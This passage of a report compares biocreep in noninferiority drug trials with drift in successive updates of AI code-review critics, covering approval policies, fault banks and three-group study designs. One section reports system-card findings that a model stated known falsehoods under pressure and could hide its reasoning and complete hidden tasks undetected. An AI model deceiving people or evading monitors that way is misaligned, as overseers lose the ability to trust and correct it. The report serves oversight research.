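Odem-Davis and Fleming identify three causes that researchers can control: the choice of comparator, the margin, and bias in the estimate of the comparator's effect. They recommend always comparing new treatments with the best one available. Everson-Stewart and Emerson had found that the choice of comparator hardly mattered. When they tried a rule that picked whichever approved drug gave an ineffective candidate the best chance of passing, the share of repetitions with an ineffective approval stayed at 6.0% in the worst setting. However, the rule used only the drugs' estimated effects, so it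 couldn't distinguish a drug that had been lucky in its trials, and would be an easy comparator, from one that was truly good. A sponsor who already knew which approved drug was weak could do more damage by choosing it as the comparator.

### How often a drug that passes is worse

Gladstone and Vach estimated how likely a treatment that passes a noninferiority trial is to be truly worse than the comparator. For each of their 174 trials, they simulated 10,000 others with the same size and margin, drawing the new treatment's true effect at random each time. Among the simulated trials that passed, they calculated the share in which the new treatment was truly worse, which they call the likelihood of degradation.

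The answer depends on how many candidates are worse to begin with, so they tried three assumptions.

| Candidates that are truly worse | Average share that are worse among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 36% |
| 69% | 52% |
| 84% | 68% |

Gladstone and Vach concentrated on the middle assumption. Under it, the median likelihood of degradation across the 174 trials was 56%, and the likelihood exceeded one half in 64% of them. A typical trial thus reduced the share of worse treatments only from 69% to 56%. The median was 41% in trials with death as the main outcome, and 63% in both psychiatry and diabetes trials.

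The 56% includes treatments that are worse by any amount, however small. Under the middle assumption, the average candidate has 0.9 times the comparator's odds of success. If the comparator succeeds in 82% of patients, as in the average trial with a yes-or-no outcome, the average candidate succeeds in about 80.4%. Even if the trials filtered out nothing, a chain of average candidates would take five or six steps to lose 10 percentage points. The danger is therefore a slow decline, although a few unlucky chains would lose much more.

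To limit degradation, Gladstone and Vach propose a third margin, M3, alongside M1 and M2. M3 keeps the likelihood of degradation below one half even if 69% of candidates are worse. For a comparator that succeeds in 80% of patients, M3 is between 7 and 9 points, depending on the power of the trial, which is somewhat stricter than the 10 points that trials typically use. At a success rate of 90%, M3 falls to 4 or 5 points. M3 cannot replace M2 because, unlike M2, it does not include a judgment about how much loss patients would accept.

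### Whether biocreep has happened in medicine

The available data suggest that 69% is too pessimistic for medicine as a whole. Beryl and Vach collected results from 63 registered noninferiority trials in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?* (2011) and found that the new treatments were on average slightly better than their comparators. They concluded that biocreep "is not imminent, at least on average". Gladstone and Vach later acknowledged that their assumption of 50% may be more realistic than 69%, but noted that particular fields of medicine could still be worse than average.

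Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues, in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*, reached a similar result with 170 published trials. Among the 130 comparisons that showed noninferiority, patients on the new treatment had 0.995 times as many bad outcomes as patients on the standard one, with an interval from 0.983 to 1.006. Even if the true average were at the upper limit, ten steps of that size would raise bad outcomes by only about 6%. The median margin, however, allowed 31% more bad outcomes, and three steps of that size would more than double them.

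This is good evidence against a general decline, because a long chain loses much only if its steps lose something on average. But the evidence comes from published trials, and companies may have left failures unpublished. Soonawala and colleagues also did not check whether the comparators were the best treatments available, so a new drug could have matched a mediocre comparator when a better treatment already existed.

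The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies, examined drug approvals in response to concern in Congress. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010) covers 175 applications for new drugs submitted in fiscal years 2002 to 2009. Of these, 43 included noninferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 mainly because of these trials. GAO found no evidence of biocreep among the 18.

The finding is limited because GAO examined how companies designed the trials and how the FDA reviewed them, but did not measure whether newer drugs worked less well. GAO explains that nobody can determine whether biocreep has occurred when the trials have no placebo group. Short chains did exist, since some comparators had been approved by comparison with another active drug. In 12 of the 18 cases, at least one main trial measured a substitute, such as a laboratory value, instead of how patients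 felt or how long they lived.

GAO's report gives a reason chains of drug comparisons may stay short. FDA officials said that after a drug is approved through a noninferiority trial, the next trial will most likely use the old comparator again, unless the newer drug proved superior. A rule like this prevents most of the decline in the worst-case table.

Fleming sees clear signs of harm in the treatment of ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Successive noninferiority trials helped more than a dozen antibiotics win approval for each of these conditions, and he doubts that all of them benefit patients. The FDA has since changed its position, warning in guidance from 2007 and 2008 that noninferiority trials may be unable to show that a drug works against these infections, which often clear up without treatment.

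This may not have been biocreep, however. If the earliest antibiotics had little effect on such mild infections, the later ones could be just as ineffective without any decline from one drug to the next. The trials would then have failed because they lacked assay sensitivity.

In heart medicine, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* (Leening and Mahmoud, 2021) reviews 59 recent trials and warns of biocreep when manufacturers test each new stent or heart valve only against an earlier one. The margins in these trials often allowed bad outcomes to rise by more than 50%. If each of three successive devices raised bad outcomes by 50%, they would more than triple.

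A margin can also turn out wider than planned relative to the comparator's complication rate. In one valve trial, the researchers expected complications in 30.8% of patients and accepted an increase of 8.5 percentage points, a relative increase of 28%. Only 9.6% of patients on the comparator had complications, so the same 8.5 points allowed a relative increase of 89%. Leening and Mahmoud found that researchers had overestimated the comparator's rate of bad outcomes in more than half of the cases they could check. If each new device had fewer complications than the last, a margin fixed in percentage points would become more lenient each time.

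Leening and Mahmoud also describe a stent-like scaffold that manufacturers designed to dissolve in the artery, partly so that patients could stop blood-thinning drugs sooner. It passed several noninferiority trials on early blood clots, but longer follow-up found more late clots than with ordinary stents, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. The case shows that a worse device can pass, which biocreep requires, but the failure happened in a single step rather than over a chain of comparisons.

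A decline is more likely when researchers deliberately reduce a treatment. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes this risk for trials of shorter treatment courses, in which each duration found noninferior becomes the comparator for a still shorter one. A shorter course will seldom cure more patients than a longer one, so gains are unlikely to offset the losses.

In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should no longer give people with frequent migraine a placebo for months, now that effective preventive drugs exist. They accept that testing new drugs against active drugs instead brings a risk of biocreep. They call this risk "not theoretical" for a group of recent drugs that work in similar ways but not equally well, though they report no measured decline. The leading drugs in this group have their own placebo-controlled trials,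 so a chain would begin only when later drugs win approval without such trials.

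## Drift when AI assistants are updated

A company that updates its AI critic must decide which earlier version to test the new one against. Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this decision for medical software that learns from data, such as a program that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019; final version in *Biometrics*, 2021).

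At the time, the FDA approved only "locked" software and reviewed later updates separately. In 2019 it proposed letting companies agree on rules with the agency in advance and then release updates without further review. Feng and colleagues asked which rules would prevent biocreep. They considered the risk greater for software than for drugs, because companies can change software quickly and easily.

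### When an update is acceptable

Feng and colleagues judge an update on several measures at once, usually sensitivity and specificity. Each measure k has its own noninferiority margin, ε. An update is acceptable if:

- new score on k ≥ old score on k − ε, for every measure k, and
- new score on k > old score on k, for at least one measure k.

The update must therefore be noninferior on every measure and superior on at least one. The second condition prevents a company from replacing its software with a version that is slightly worse on every measure.

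However, repeated updates can get around the second condition. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points. An update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, so it is acceptable. The next update raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5, so it is also acceptable compared with the version before it. After both updates, sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower than at the start.

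In the running case, the measures would be the reviewers' catch rate and false-alarm rate. A company that wants the critic for speed might add review time as a third measure, and the catch rate could then fall with every update. If each of five updates cut review time by 5% and lowered the catch rate by 2 points, each would meet the rule when compared with its predecessor. After all five, review would take about 23% less time, but the catch rate would have fallen from 80% to 70%.

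### Choosing which version to compare with

Feng and colleagues compared four main policies for approving updates:

- **Reset** compares each update with the latest approved version.
- **Baseline** compares each update with the first version.
- **BAC**, short for bad approval count, compares each update with every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- **BABR**, short for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but allows more errors when the software has clearly improved.

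Under Reset and Baseline, every test uses a 5% significance level, no matter how many tests the company runs. BAC and BABR instead share one error budget across all tests. They count an approval as bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. In the simulations, BAC allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any 15 consecutive rounds. If a company proposes one update per round and spreads the budget evenly, each update is tested at a significance level of a little over 1%.

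BAC tests an update against the oldest version first and stops at the first failure, so comparing the update with several versions uses no extra budget. The company gets the budget for an update back once that update leaves the window. Without a window, the budget would eventually run out and the company could hardly approve anything.

BABR gives the company more budget when a version proves superior to the previous "benchmark", the last version to have proved superior in this way. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a company could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two similar versions.

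### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues used a margin of 5 points for both sensitivity and specificity, and ran each simulation 50 times. In one simulation, the developer proposed updates that alternately worsened the two measures, as in the example above. In another, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between getting worse and getting better, switching every 10 rounds. The table gives average results, and its counts of approved versions include the first.

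| Policy | Worsening updates: versions approved | Worsening updates: final sensitivity, specificity | Rising and falling updates: versions approved | Rising and falling updates: final sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 1.0 | 78.8%, 78.7% | 1.0 | 69.7%, 69.7% |
| Reset | 9.9 | 71.5%, 71.9% | 3.7 | 80.1%, 80.1% |
| Baseline | 2.2 | 77.9%, 77.8% | 43.4 | 74.9%, 74.9% |
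| BAC | 2.0 | 77.8%, 78.1% | 2.9 | 79.9%, 79.9% |
| BABR | 1.9 | 77.7%, 78.2% | 2.9 | 79.9%, 79.9% |

When updates kept getting worse, both measures fell by about 7 points under Reset, although the rule allows a loss of at most 5 points in one step. Baseline prevented most of this decline. After two of these updates, the software was no longer better than the first version on either measure, so it failed the second condition.

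Baseline did badly when the quality of the updates rose and fell. The first version was right only about 70% of the time, so once the software had improved to around 80%, almost any later version still looked acceptable compared with the first. Baseline approved dozens of updates, and the software's quality swung up and down. Sensitivity under Baseline averaged 76.6% over all the rounds, hardly better than the 76.2% from approving every update without a test. Reset averaged 79.1% and BAC 78.7%.

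Reset therefore works well if most updates are improvements or if bad ones are bad enough to fail. The first simulation was an extreme case because the developer proposed only small, carefully balanced declines. Feng and colleagues note that a company could still propose worse software without meaning to, for example by making it simpler or cheaper. A company could do this by replacing its AI critic with a smaller, cheaper model.

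BAC and BABR avoided large losses in both simulations, but they are slower to approve good updates. When every proposed version was 4 points better than the current one on both measures, sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the run under BAC, 75.7% under BABR, 77.1% under Reset and 79.0% when every update was approved. By the end, sensitivity had reached about 80% under all four policies.

An error budget also makes each study larger. Suppose a company updates its critic four times a year and wants the expected number of bad approvals over the year to be at most 0.025, the risk from a single study in the running case. Each study then needs a significance level of about 0.6% instead of 2.5%. With a 5-point margin and 90% power, that requires about 1,830 planted faults per group instead of 1,345. Adding groups that use older versions would make the study larger still.

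### The assumption of a stable population

The error control in BAC and BABR assumes that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also notes that the methods control errors only if the data over the whole period are independent and come from the same distribution.

Feng and colleagues found that BAC still worked when the software's accuracy rose and fell over time, as long as a worse version remained worse throughout. It failed when the ranking of the versions kept changing, because bad updates looked good at certain moments. Sensitivity then averaged 68.7% under BAC, but would have averaged 71.2% if the company had kept the first version.

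A new coding agent could change which of two critics helps code reviewers catch more faults. Suppose reviewers using critic A catch 85% of simple slips and 50% of misunderstood requirements, while those using critic B catch 78% and 70%. If 80% of the faults are slips, A is better by 1.6 points (78.0% against 76.4%). If a new agent makes fewer slips, so that they account for only 30% of faults, B is better by about 12 points (72.4% against 60.5%). A company that had tested B against A on the old agent's faults would have learned little about which to use with the new agent.

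Feng and colleagues suggest tracking the recent performance of every version a company has proposed, to check that the ranking stays stable. This is easy for software, which can process new patients' data automatically, but with a code critic it would mean paying reviewers to keep using old versions. They also concede that BAC and BABR cannot control errors indefinitely without a large loss in the software's average performance. One possible solution they suggest is for human experts to review the software fully every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. In their *Rejoinder to Discussions on "Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software"* (2021), they agree that the policies need substantial further work before anyone can know whether they are safe to use in practice.

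### A chain of three critics

The choice of comparator has a similar effect in the running case. Suppose unassisted reviewers catch 80% of faults and a company introduces three AI critics in turn, each of which lowers the catch rate by another 2 points. Every study uses a 5-point margin and 1,345 new planted faults per group.

| Critic | True catch rate with the critic | Chance of passing against its predecessor | Chance of passing against unassisted review |
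|---|---|---|---|
| First | 78% | 48% | 48% |
| Second | 76% | 46% | 9% |
| Third | 74% | 44% | 0.5% |

The first critic's predecessor is unassisted review, so its chance of passing is the same in both comparisons. When the company compares each later critic with the one before, the true loss is always 2 points, and the chance of passing drops slightly only because lower catch rates make the results more variable. Compared with unassisted review, the second critic's true loss is 4 points and the third's is 6. The third critic's loss exceeds the margin, so its chance of passing is below 2.5%.

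The chance that all three critics pass is about 1 in 10 when each is compared with its predecessor, and about 1 in 4,600 when each is compared with unassisted review.

Comparing every critic with unassisted review has the same weakness as Baseline. Suppose the first critic raises the catch rate from 80% to 88%, and an update a week later lowers it to 78%. Reviewers now miss 10 percentage points more of the faults, yet the update has a 48% chance of passing a comparison with unassisted review. It would have almost no chance of passing a comparison with the first critic.

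### Frequent releases and withdrawn versions

AI models are updated often enough for a long chain of comparisons to form quickly. Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Mythos 5.1, is dated 1 September. A company that updated its critic at that pace would complete ten comparisons in about two and a half years.

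The company may also be forced to update. If it rents the model behind its critic and the supplier withdraws that model, it cannot keep using the old version while it studies the new one, or include the old version as a comparator in later studies. Feng and colleagues point out that drug and device makers have sometimes changed products partly to make it harder for competitors to compare themselves with the benchmark. An AI supplier can cause the same difficulty without that motive.

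Unassisted review remains available as a comparator, but its catch rate may fall if reviewers lose skill.

### Trying many candidates

The chances in the table are for a company that tests one critic at each step. A company that can easily change the model, the instructions or the number of comments may test several critics and adopt the first that passes. With up to three tries at each step, each using a critic as bad as the one in the table, the chance of going down all three steps rises from 10% to 59%. If the company compares every critic with unassisted review, the chance is only 0.3%.

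Testing many candidates also raises the chance that a very bad critic passes. A critic with a true loss of exactly 5 points has a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company compares ten such critics with the same unassisted group, the chance that at least one passes is about 15%. The company can keep the overall risk at or below 2.5% by dividing the significance level by ten, but only if it counts every candidate it tried.

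Few companies would pay reviewers to test ten critics. A cheaper method is to run each critic alone on a set of planted faults, then test only the one that flags the most with people. If the study with people reuses those faults, the chosen critic is likely to look better than it is, because part of its high score was luck with those faults. Using different faults in the study avoids this bias.

### Reusing the same planted faults

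Inventing hundreds of realistic faults is expensive, so a company will be tempted to reuse the same set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) warns that repeatedly using test data to guide new choices can easily lead to overfitting, in which a system does well on the test data but not on new data.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the faults their AI critic flags and 50% of those it misses. The critic flags 70% of faults, so the catch rate is 78%, compared with 80% without help. The developer studies the planted faults the critic missed and adjusts it until it flags 85% of all the planted faults, but it still flags only 70% of new ones. If the company repeats the study with the same faults and new reviewers, the catch rate will be about 84%. This would appear to be a 4-point improvement over working without help, although in real work the critic still lowers the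 rate by 2 points.

Using the same reviewers would add another problem, because they may remember the faults and be unable to review them as if they were new. Software can be retested on the same cases without this problem, as long as nobody trains it on them.

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) offers a partial solution for medical software. The developer learns only whether an update passed, not its score or which cases it got wrong. This limits what the developer can learn about the test, but a pass or a fail can still influence the next proposal, so the number of updates the developer might propose doubles with each round. Over four rounds there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible tests, and over ten rounds there are 1,023.

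The simplest correction divides the significance level among all possible tests. A 5% level then leaves about 0.3% per test over four rounds and 0.005% over ten, so good updates rarely pass. Feng, Pennello and colleagues lose less statistical power by transferring an approved update's share of the significance level to later tests. They also account for the similar mistakes that successive versions of the same software usually make. In their experiments, these methods still controlled the rate of bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

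The policies that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied avoid the problem by testing each update only on data collected after the developer proposed it. Hospitals collect such data routinely, but a company that relies on planted faults would have to write new ones for every update.

### Better critics that make reviewers worse

A new critic can find more faults than the old one and still lower the reviewers' catch rate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) explains how this can happen when an update changes the kinds of mistakes an AI system makes. In its example, a doctor learns over a year that the system's advice on elderly patients is reliable. If an update improves the system overall but makes its advice on those patients worse, the doctor may keep trusting that advice.

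The table gives an invented example for code review. Half of the faults are in database code, where reviewers have learned to rely on the critic. Reviewers catch 90% of the faults the critic flags, both in database code and elsewhere. Of the faults it misses, they catch 20% in database code and 70% elsewhere.

| | Old critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Database faults the critic flags | 95% | 80% |
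| Other faults the critic flags | 45% | 75% |
| All faults the critic flags | 70% | 77.5% |
| Reviewers' catch rate with the critic | 82.8% | 80.5% |

The new critic flags 7.5 points more faults, but the reviewers catch about 2 points fewer. The loss may disappear once the reviewers notice that the new critic is less reliable on database code. But if updates are frequent, they may have to change their habits again before they have adjusted to the last version.

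A company that tests successive critics without including reviewers would miss this loss, whichever version it compared them with. The evidence from Feng, Emerson and Simon has the same gap, because they simulated the accuracy of software and not the decisions of people using it.

### How regulators compare software updates

The FDA now lets companies agree on future updates in advance, as it proposed in 2019. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The December 2024 text says that tests of an updated AI model should compare the updated device with both the original version and the last modified version. In the FDA's example, the maker of a patient monitor wants to reduce false alarms. The update must significantly lower the false-alarm rate while keeping sensitivity within a noninferiority margin of the original device.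 This has the same form as the rule that Feng, Emerson and Simon used, with the first version as the comparator for sensitivity.

US law also limits drift from one company's device to another's. Many devices reach the market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. If the existing device has been updated under an agreed plan, the new device must match the version from before those updates. The updated version can become a comparator only after the FDA has cleared it in a new application. A chain of comparisons can still form, but the FDA must review each step.

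China's regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, also uses a fixed comparator, but with a less suitable test. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, a company that retrains its software on new data must compare the new version with the last registered one. The company must submit the update for review if performance differs significantly, and can otherwise handle it internally.

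A small test makes it easier to avoid review. Suppose retraining lowers sensitivity from 80% to 70%, and the company tests each version on a separate set of 100 patients with the disease. The difference would fail to reach statistical significance more than 60% of the time. Testing both versions on the same patients would usually detect such a drop more often.

### What AI developers compare new models with

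AI developers often describe a new model's safety by comparing it with earlier models. In its release post for Mythos 5, Anthropic called the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping with misuse, "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier Claude model. In the June system card, Anthropic described the two as roughly comparable and Mythos 5 as slightly worse than Mythos Preview, another earlier model. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Opus 5.

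These comparisons do not show a steady decline, since Mythos 5.1 improved on its direct predecessor. They also do not settle how Mythos 5.1 compares with Mythos Preview, because the model between them was worse than both. "Roughly comparable" is a weaker claim than noninferiority.

Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. It was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at completing hidden tasks without detection. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These are regressions or warning signs in one model, but drift would require losses that accumulate over several versions.

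The system cards also evaluate the models themselves, not people who use them to check other AI systems. Simulations and the way companies release models make drift in AI-assisted oversight a plausible risk, but no published study appears to have measured human overseers' catch rate through a series of updates to their assistant.

Anthropic also makes some judgements on scales that do not depend on the previous model. In September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The same system card reports that Mythos 5.1 behaved better than Mythos 5. A reader who saw only that comparison would not learn that Anthropic had become more concerned about the overall risk.

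Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are fixed in a similar way. A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. A series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, would eventually cross CB-2. An equivalent for oversight would be a minimum catch rate that stays the same whichever critic the reviewers use.

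A standard based on a trend can allow drift. In September, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research as low partly because the model's ability to speed up the company's own research was "in line with current trends". If that trend is rising, each new model can be in line with it while the speed-up keeps growing. Anthropic's other reason was that the model remained much less capable than the company's human researchers and engineers, which is closer to a fixed standard.

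## Study designs that hold the standard fixed

Most noninferiority trials of drugs have no placebo group, because withholding an effective treatment would be unethical. Lev and colleagues point out that patients on placebo in migraine-prevention trials go 12 to 24 weeks without effective treatment. A study of oversight can include a no-review group if it uses recorded or simulated cases, because a fault left unreviewed in those cases harms nobody.

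The European Medicines Agency considers a trial that compares a new treatment with both an established one and a placebo the best design scientifically, though often hard to justify ethically. Such a trial may be necessary when the established treatment's effect varies so much that no margin would be credible. *Using information from network meta-analyses to optimize the power and sample allocation*, which uses antibiotics for cattle as its example, recommends including an untreated group when no reliable past data show that the standard drug works. Many companies probably lack such data for code review, because they have never measured what their reviewers add to the automated tests.

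### Three groups and a preserved fraction

Write P for the share of faults that the automatic tests catch with no human review, C for the share that tests and unassisted reviewers catch together, and T for the share that tests and assisted reviewers catch together. The evaluator wants to show that assisted reviewers keep more than a fraction θ of what unassisted reviewers add:

(T − P) / (C − P) > θ

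Mielke and Munk (2009), in *The assessment and planning of non-inferiority trials for retention of effect hypotheses*, test this claim in a rearranged form, which is equivalent as long as C is larger than P:

T − θC − (1 − θ)P > 0

Assisted review must therefore beat a weighted average of unassisted review and no review. If θ is 0, it only has to beat no review, and if θ is 1, it has to beat unassisted review. The rearranged form is easier to test because a ratio becomes very unstable when its denominator is small and uncertain, whereas a weighted sum has an ordinary standard error:

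SE = √[T(1 − T)/n_T + θ²C(1 − C)/n_C + (1 − θ)²P(1 − P)/n_P]

In an invented example, the tests alone catch 40% of faults, the tests plus unassisted review catch 55%, and the tests plus assisted review catch 53%. The company wants to preserve half of the reviewers' contribution. The assisted and no-review groups each have 1,000 planted faults, and the unassisted group has 500.

- Assisted reviewers keep 13 of the 15 points, or 87%.
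- The weighted sum is 53 − 0.5 × 55 − 0.5 × 40 = 5.5 points.
- Its standard error is 2.1 points, so the lower limit of the 95% interval is about 1.4.

The lower limit is above zero, so the assistant passes.

The unassisted group can be smaller because its catch rate counts half as much in the sum. As a rule of thumb, Mielke and Munk recommend sizing the new-treatment, established-treatment and placebo groups in the ratio 1 : θ : (1 − θ). This ratio suits oversight studies because unassisted review takes the most work and the no-review group needs no reviewers.

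The next table shows how many planted faults each group of reviewers needs for a 90% chance of passing if the assistant makes no difference. The tests alone catch 40% of the faults, and θ is 0.5. As before, the figures don't account for the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer.

| What unassisted reviewers add to the tests | Faults for assisted reviewers | Faults for unassisted reviewers |
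|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 920 | 460 |
| 9 points | 2,580 | 1,290 |
| 4 points | 12,900 | 6,450 |
| 2 points | 51,100 | 25,500 |

The two-group study described earlier needed about 2,570 faults per group because its margin was half of 9 points, a cautious estimate of how much reviewers add. A three-group study directly measures how much they add. If they actually add 15 points, it needs just over a quarter as many reviews in total.

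### When unassisted reviewers add almost nothing

The table also shows that the study becomes impractical as C − P approaches zero. A pass also means something different when C − P is small, as one of Mielke and Munk's examples illustrates. In a trial of treatments for depression, 50.0% of patients recovered on duloxetine, 36.9% on the established drug paroxetine and 29.5% on placebo. Duloxetine passed the test for keeping at least 80% of paroxetine's effect (p = 0.018). But paroxetine beat placebo by only 7.4 percentage points, with an interval from about −7 to 21, so the trial did not establish that paroxetine had an effect to keep. Duloxetine's advantage of about 20 points over placebo is more informative.

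Scharpenberg and Brannath (2023), in *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design*, call noninferiority to an ineffective comparator "easy and worthless". With a fixed margin, even a useless treatment can pass such a comparison. The preserved-fraction test is safer because, when the comparator is only as effective as placebo, it requires the treatment to be better than placebo.

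A threshold halfway between P, the catch rate of the tests alone, and C, the catch rate after unassisted review, fails if C is below P. This could happen if reviewers approve changes that the tests had correctly rejected. Suppose the tests alone catch 40% of faults, but only 36% are still caught after unassisted reviewers overrule some of the rejections. The threshold would be 38%, so an assistant with a catch rate of 39% could pass despite being worse than no review.

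Trials therefore add a preliminary test, but statisticians disagree about which one. Some require the established treatment to beat placebo, while others require the new treatment to do so, because a good new drug should not fail just because the old one did. For fixed margins, *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials* uses a stricter rule that requires the established treatment to beat placebo by more than the margin. In oversight, this rule would show when an outdated margin had come to exceed the entire benefit that reviewers add.

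*Single-stage, three-arm, adaptive test strategies for non-inferiority trials* (Brannath, Scharpenberg and Schmidt, 2021) describes a trial that can succeed even if the comparator fails to beat placebo. The new treatment must first beat placebo. If the comparator also beats placebo significantly, the trial tests noninferiority as usual. Otherwise, the new treatment must beat placebo by more than a fixed amount based on the comparator's past effect. Suppose unassisted reviewers once added 15 points and the company wants to preserve half of that. Assisted reviewers would then have to add more than 7.5 points, even if unassisted reviewers no longer add anything.

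This makes the study harder to plan. In one of Brannath and colleagues' calculations, a trial with 1,244 participants has a 90% chance of success if the comparator works as well as it did in the past. The chance falls to 71% if the comparator is half as effective and to 60% if it has no effect.

A no-review group protects against a useless assistant, but not against a general decline in reviewing. If unassisted reviewers lose skill and C falls from 55% to 48%, the catch rate that assisted reviewers must beat falls from 47.5% to 44%. The other safeguards have to prevent this. The false-alarm rate still needs its own margin.

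### Keeping the original comparator in every study

A company that updates its critic can include three groups of reviewers in each study: one unassisted, one with the current critic and one with the new critic. To pass, the new critic has to be shown noninferior to both unassisted review and the current critic. The comparison with unassisted review limits the total loss to one margin, however many updates the company makes. The comparison with the current critic keeps the company from replacing a good critic with a much worse one that still matches unassisted review. A bad critic can still pass any one study by chance, so a company with many updates also needs to control its error rate across them.

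With a 5-point margin and 1,345 planted faults per group, the third group increases the number of reviews from 2,690 to 4,035. The company can offset some of this increase by testing several candidates together. *Recommendations for designing and analysing multi-arm non-inferiority trials* notes that sharing one control group requires fewer patients than running separate trials.

All groups can also review the same faults, so that none gets an easier set. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) uses this approach to compare four forms of oversight of a clinical AI system. For each original error, annotators review the four outcomes in random order, without knowing which form of oversight produced each one, and record whether the error persisted and whether a new problem appeared. The analysis compares the four outcomes for each error, which removes the variation caused by some errors being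 harder to correct.

For drug trials, Lev and colleagues suggest basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials. A company could similarly allow a total loss of 5 points from the catch rate of unassisted review. If the first critic lost an estimated 2 points, the second could lose at most 3 more. This avoids the need for a new unassisted group, but errors in the estimates accumulate, and the original catch rate may no longer hold.

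### Remeasuring unassisted performance

The company can check whether the original rate still holds by measuring unassisted review on a schedule and whenever it changes the coding agent or the tests. It could spread the work out by having reviewers look for 30 planted faults a week without the critic. At a catch rate of 80%, three months of this would estimate the rate to within about 4 percentage points, and a year to within about 2, so a sudden drop would take months to confirm.

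Some of this unassisted work could also be useful in itself, if reviewers check real changes that the critic has not flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar arrangement for the US food assistance programme. The share of detectable errors that the AI flagged ranged from 60% to 100%. Between 17 and 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors with AI-only review, compared with 25 to 27 when ordinary review also covered cases the AI had not flagged. Adding ordinary review therefore made the number that met the target depend less on how well the AI detected errors.

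The schedule is more informative if it includes faults from both the old coding agent and the new one. Suppose reviewers used to catch 80% of the old agent's faults. If they still do but catch only 65% of the new agent's, the new agent's faults are harder to find. If they now catch 70% of both, they have probably lost skill or are making less effort.

Remeasurement can lower the standard if the company treats every new figure as the new target. If unassisted reviewers drop from 80% to 74%, the company should use the lower figure to check that its margin is still smaller than the reviewers' contribution, but it should still reject assistants that would have failed against the original 80%.

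### A bank of fresh planted faults

Repeated studies require a large bank of planted faults that neither the reviewers nor the critic's developers have seen. The company has to retire faults after use and add new ones that resemble the current agent's mistakes. Writing and checking the faults is probably the largest cost.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, and did about equally well on omissions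 and other objective errors. The comparison is only indicative because the tasks differ, but a bank of planted errors with few omissions could make an AI critic look better than it is.

Litvak also notes that nobody knows how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. Every fault bank has this problem, and adding recently discovered mistakes solves only part of it. Litvak published the errors so that other researchers could build on them, but a company that needs unseen faults should keep its own bank private.

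A fixed bank of faults becomes outdated, but refreshing it makes results from different years hard to compare. One solution is to replace only part of the bank each time and have the same unassisted reviewers check both old and new faults. Suppose they catch 80% of the old faults and 72% of the new ones. If the people who wrote the new faults made them harder to catch than real ones, the company should allow for the 8-point difference when it compares results. If the new agent's real faults are that much harder to catch, the lower rate is a loss of oversight and the company should not adjust for it.

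The share of changes that contain a fault should also stay the same between studies, since reviewers who expect more faults may catch more of them. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer with access to the true error rate checked more when the rate was higher.

### An absolute minimum catch rate

The company can also require assisted reviewers to catch more than a fixed share of planted faults, such as 75%, regardless of how the comparator performs. Successive updates then can't take the catch rate below 75% unless an assistant that falls below this floor passes a study by mistake. If assisted reviewers truly catch 80%, showing that they exceed 75% takes about 670 planted faults in a single group, compared with 2,690 in total for a two-group comparison with a 5-point margin.

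Testing against the floor is cheap because it needs no unassisted reviewers, but the result depends entirely on how hard the planted faults are to catch. A company could pass by planting easier ones. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* warns of a similar problem with fixed cure rates in medicine, since a trial's patients may differ from those in earlier studies. A floor also allows a large loss from a high starting point, so an update that lowers the catch rate from 88% to 78% would still pass. The company needs a maximum false-alarm rate as well as the floor.

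### Requiring superiority on one outcome

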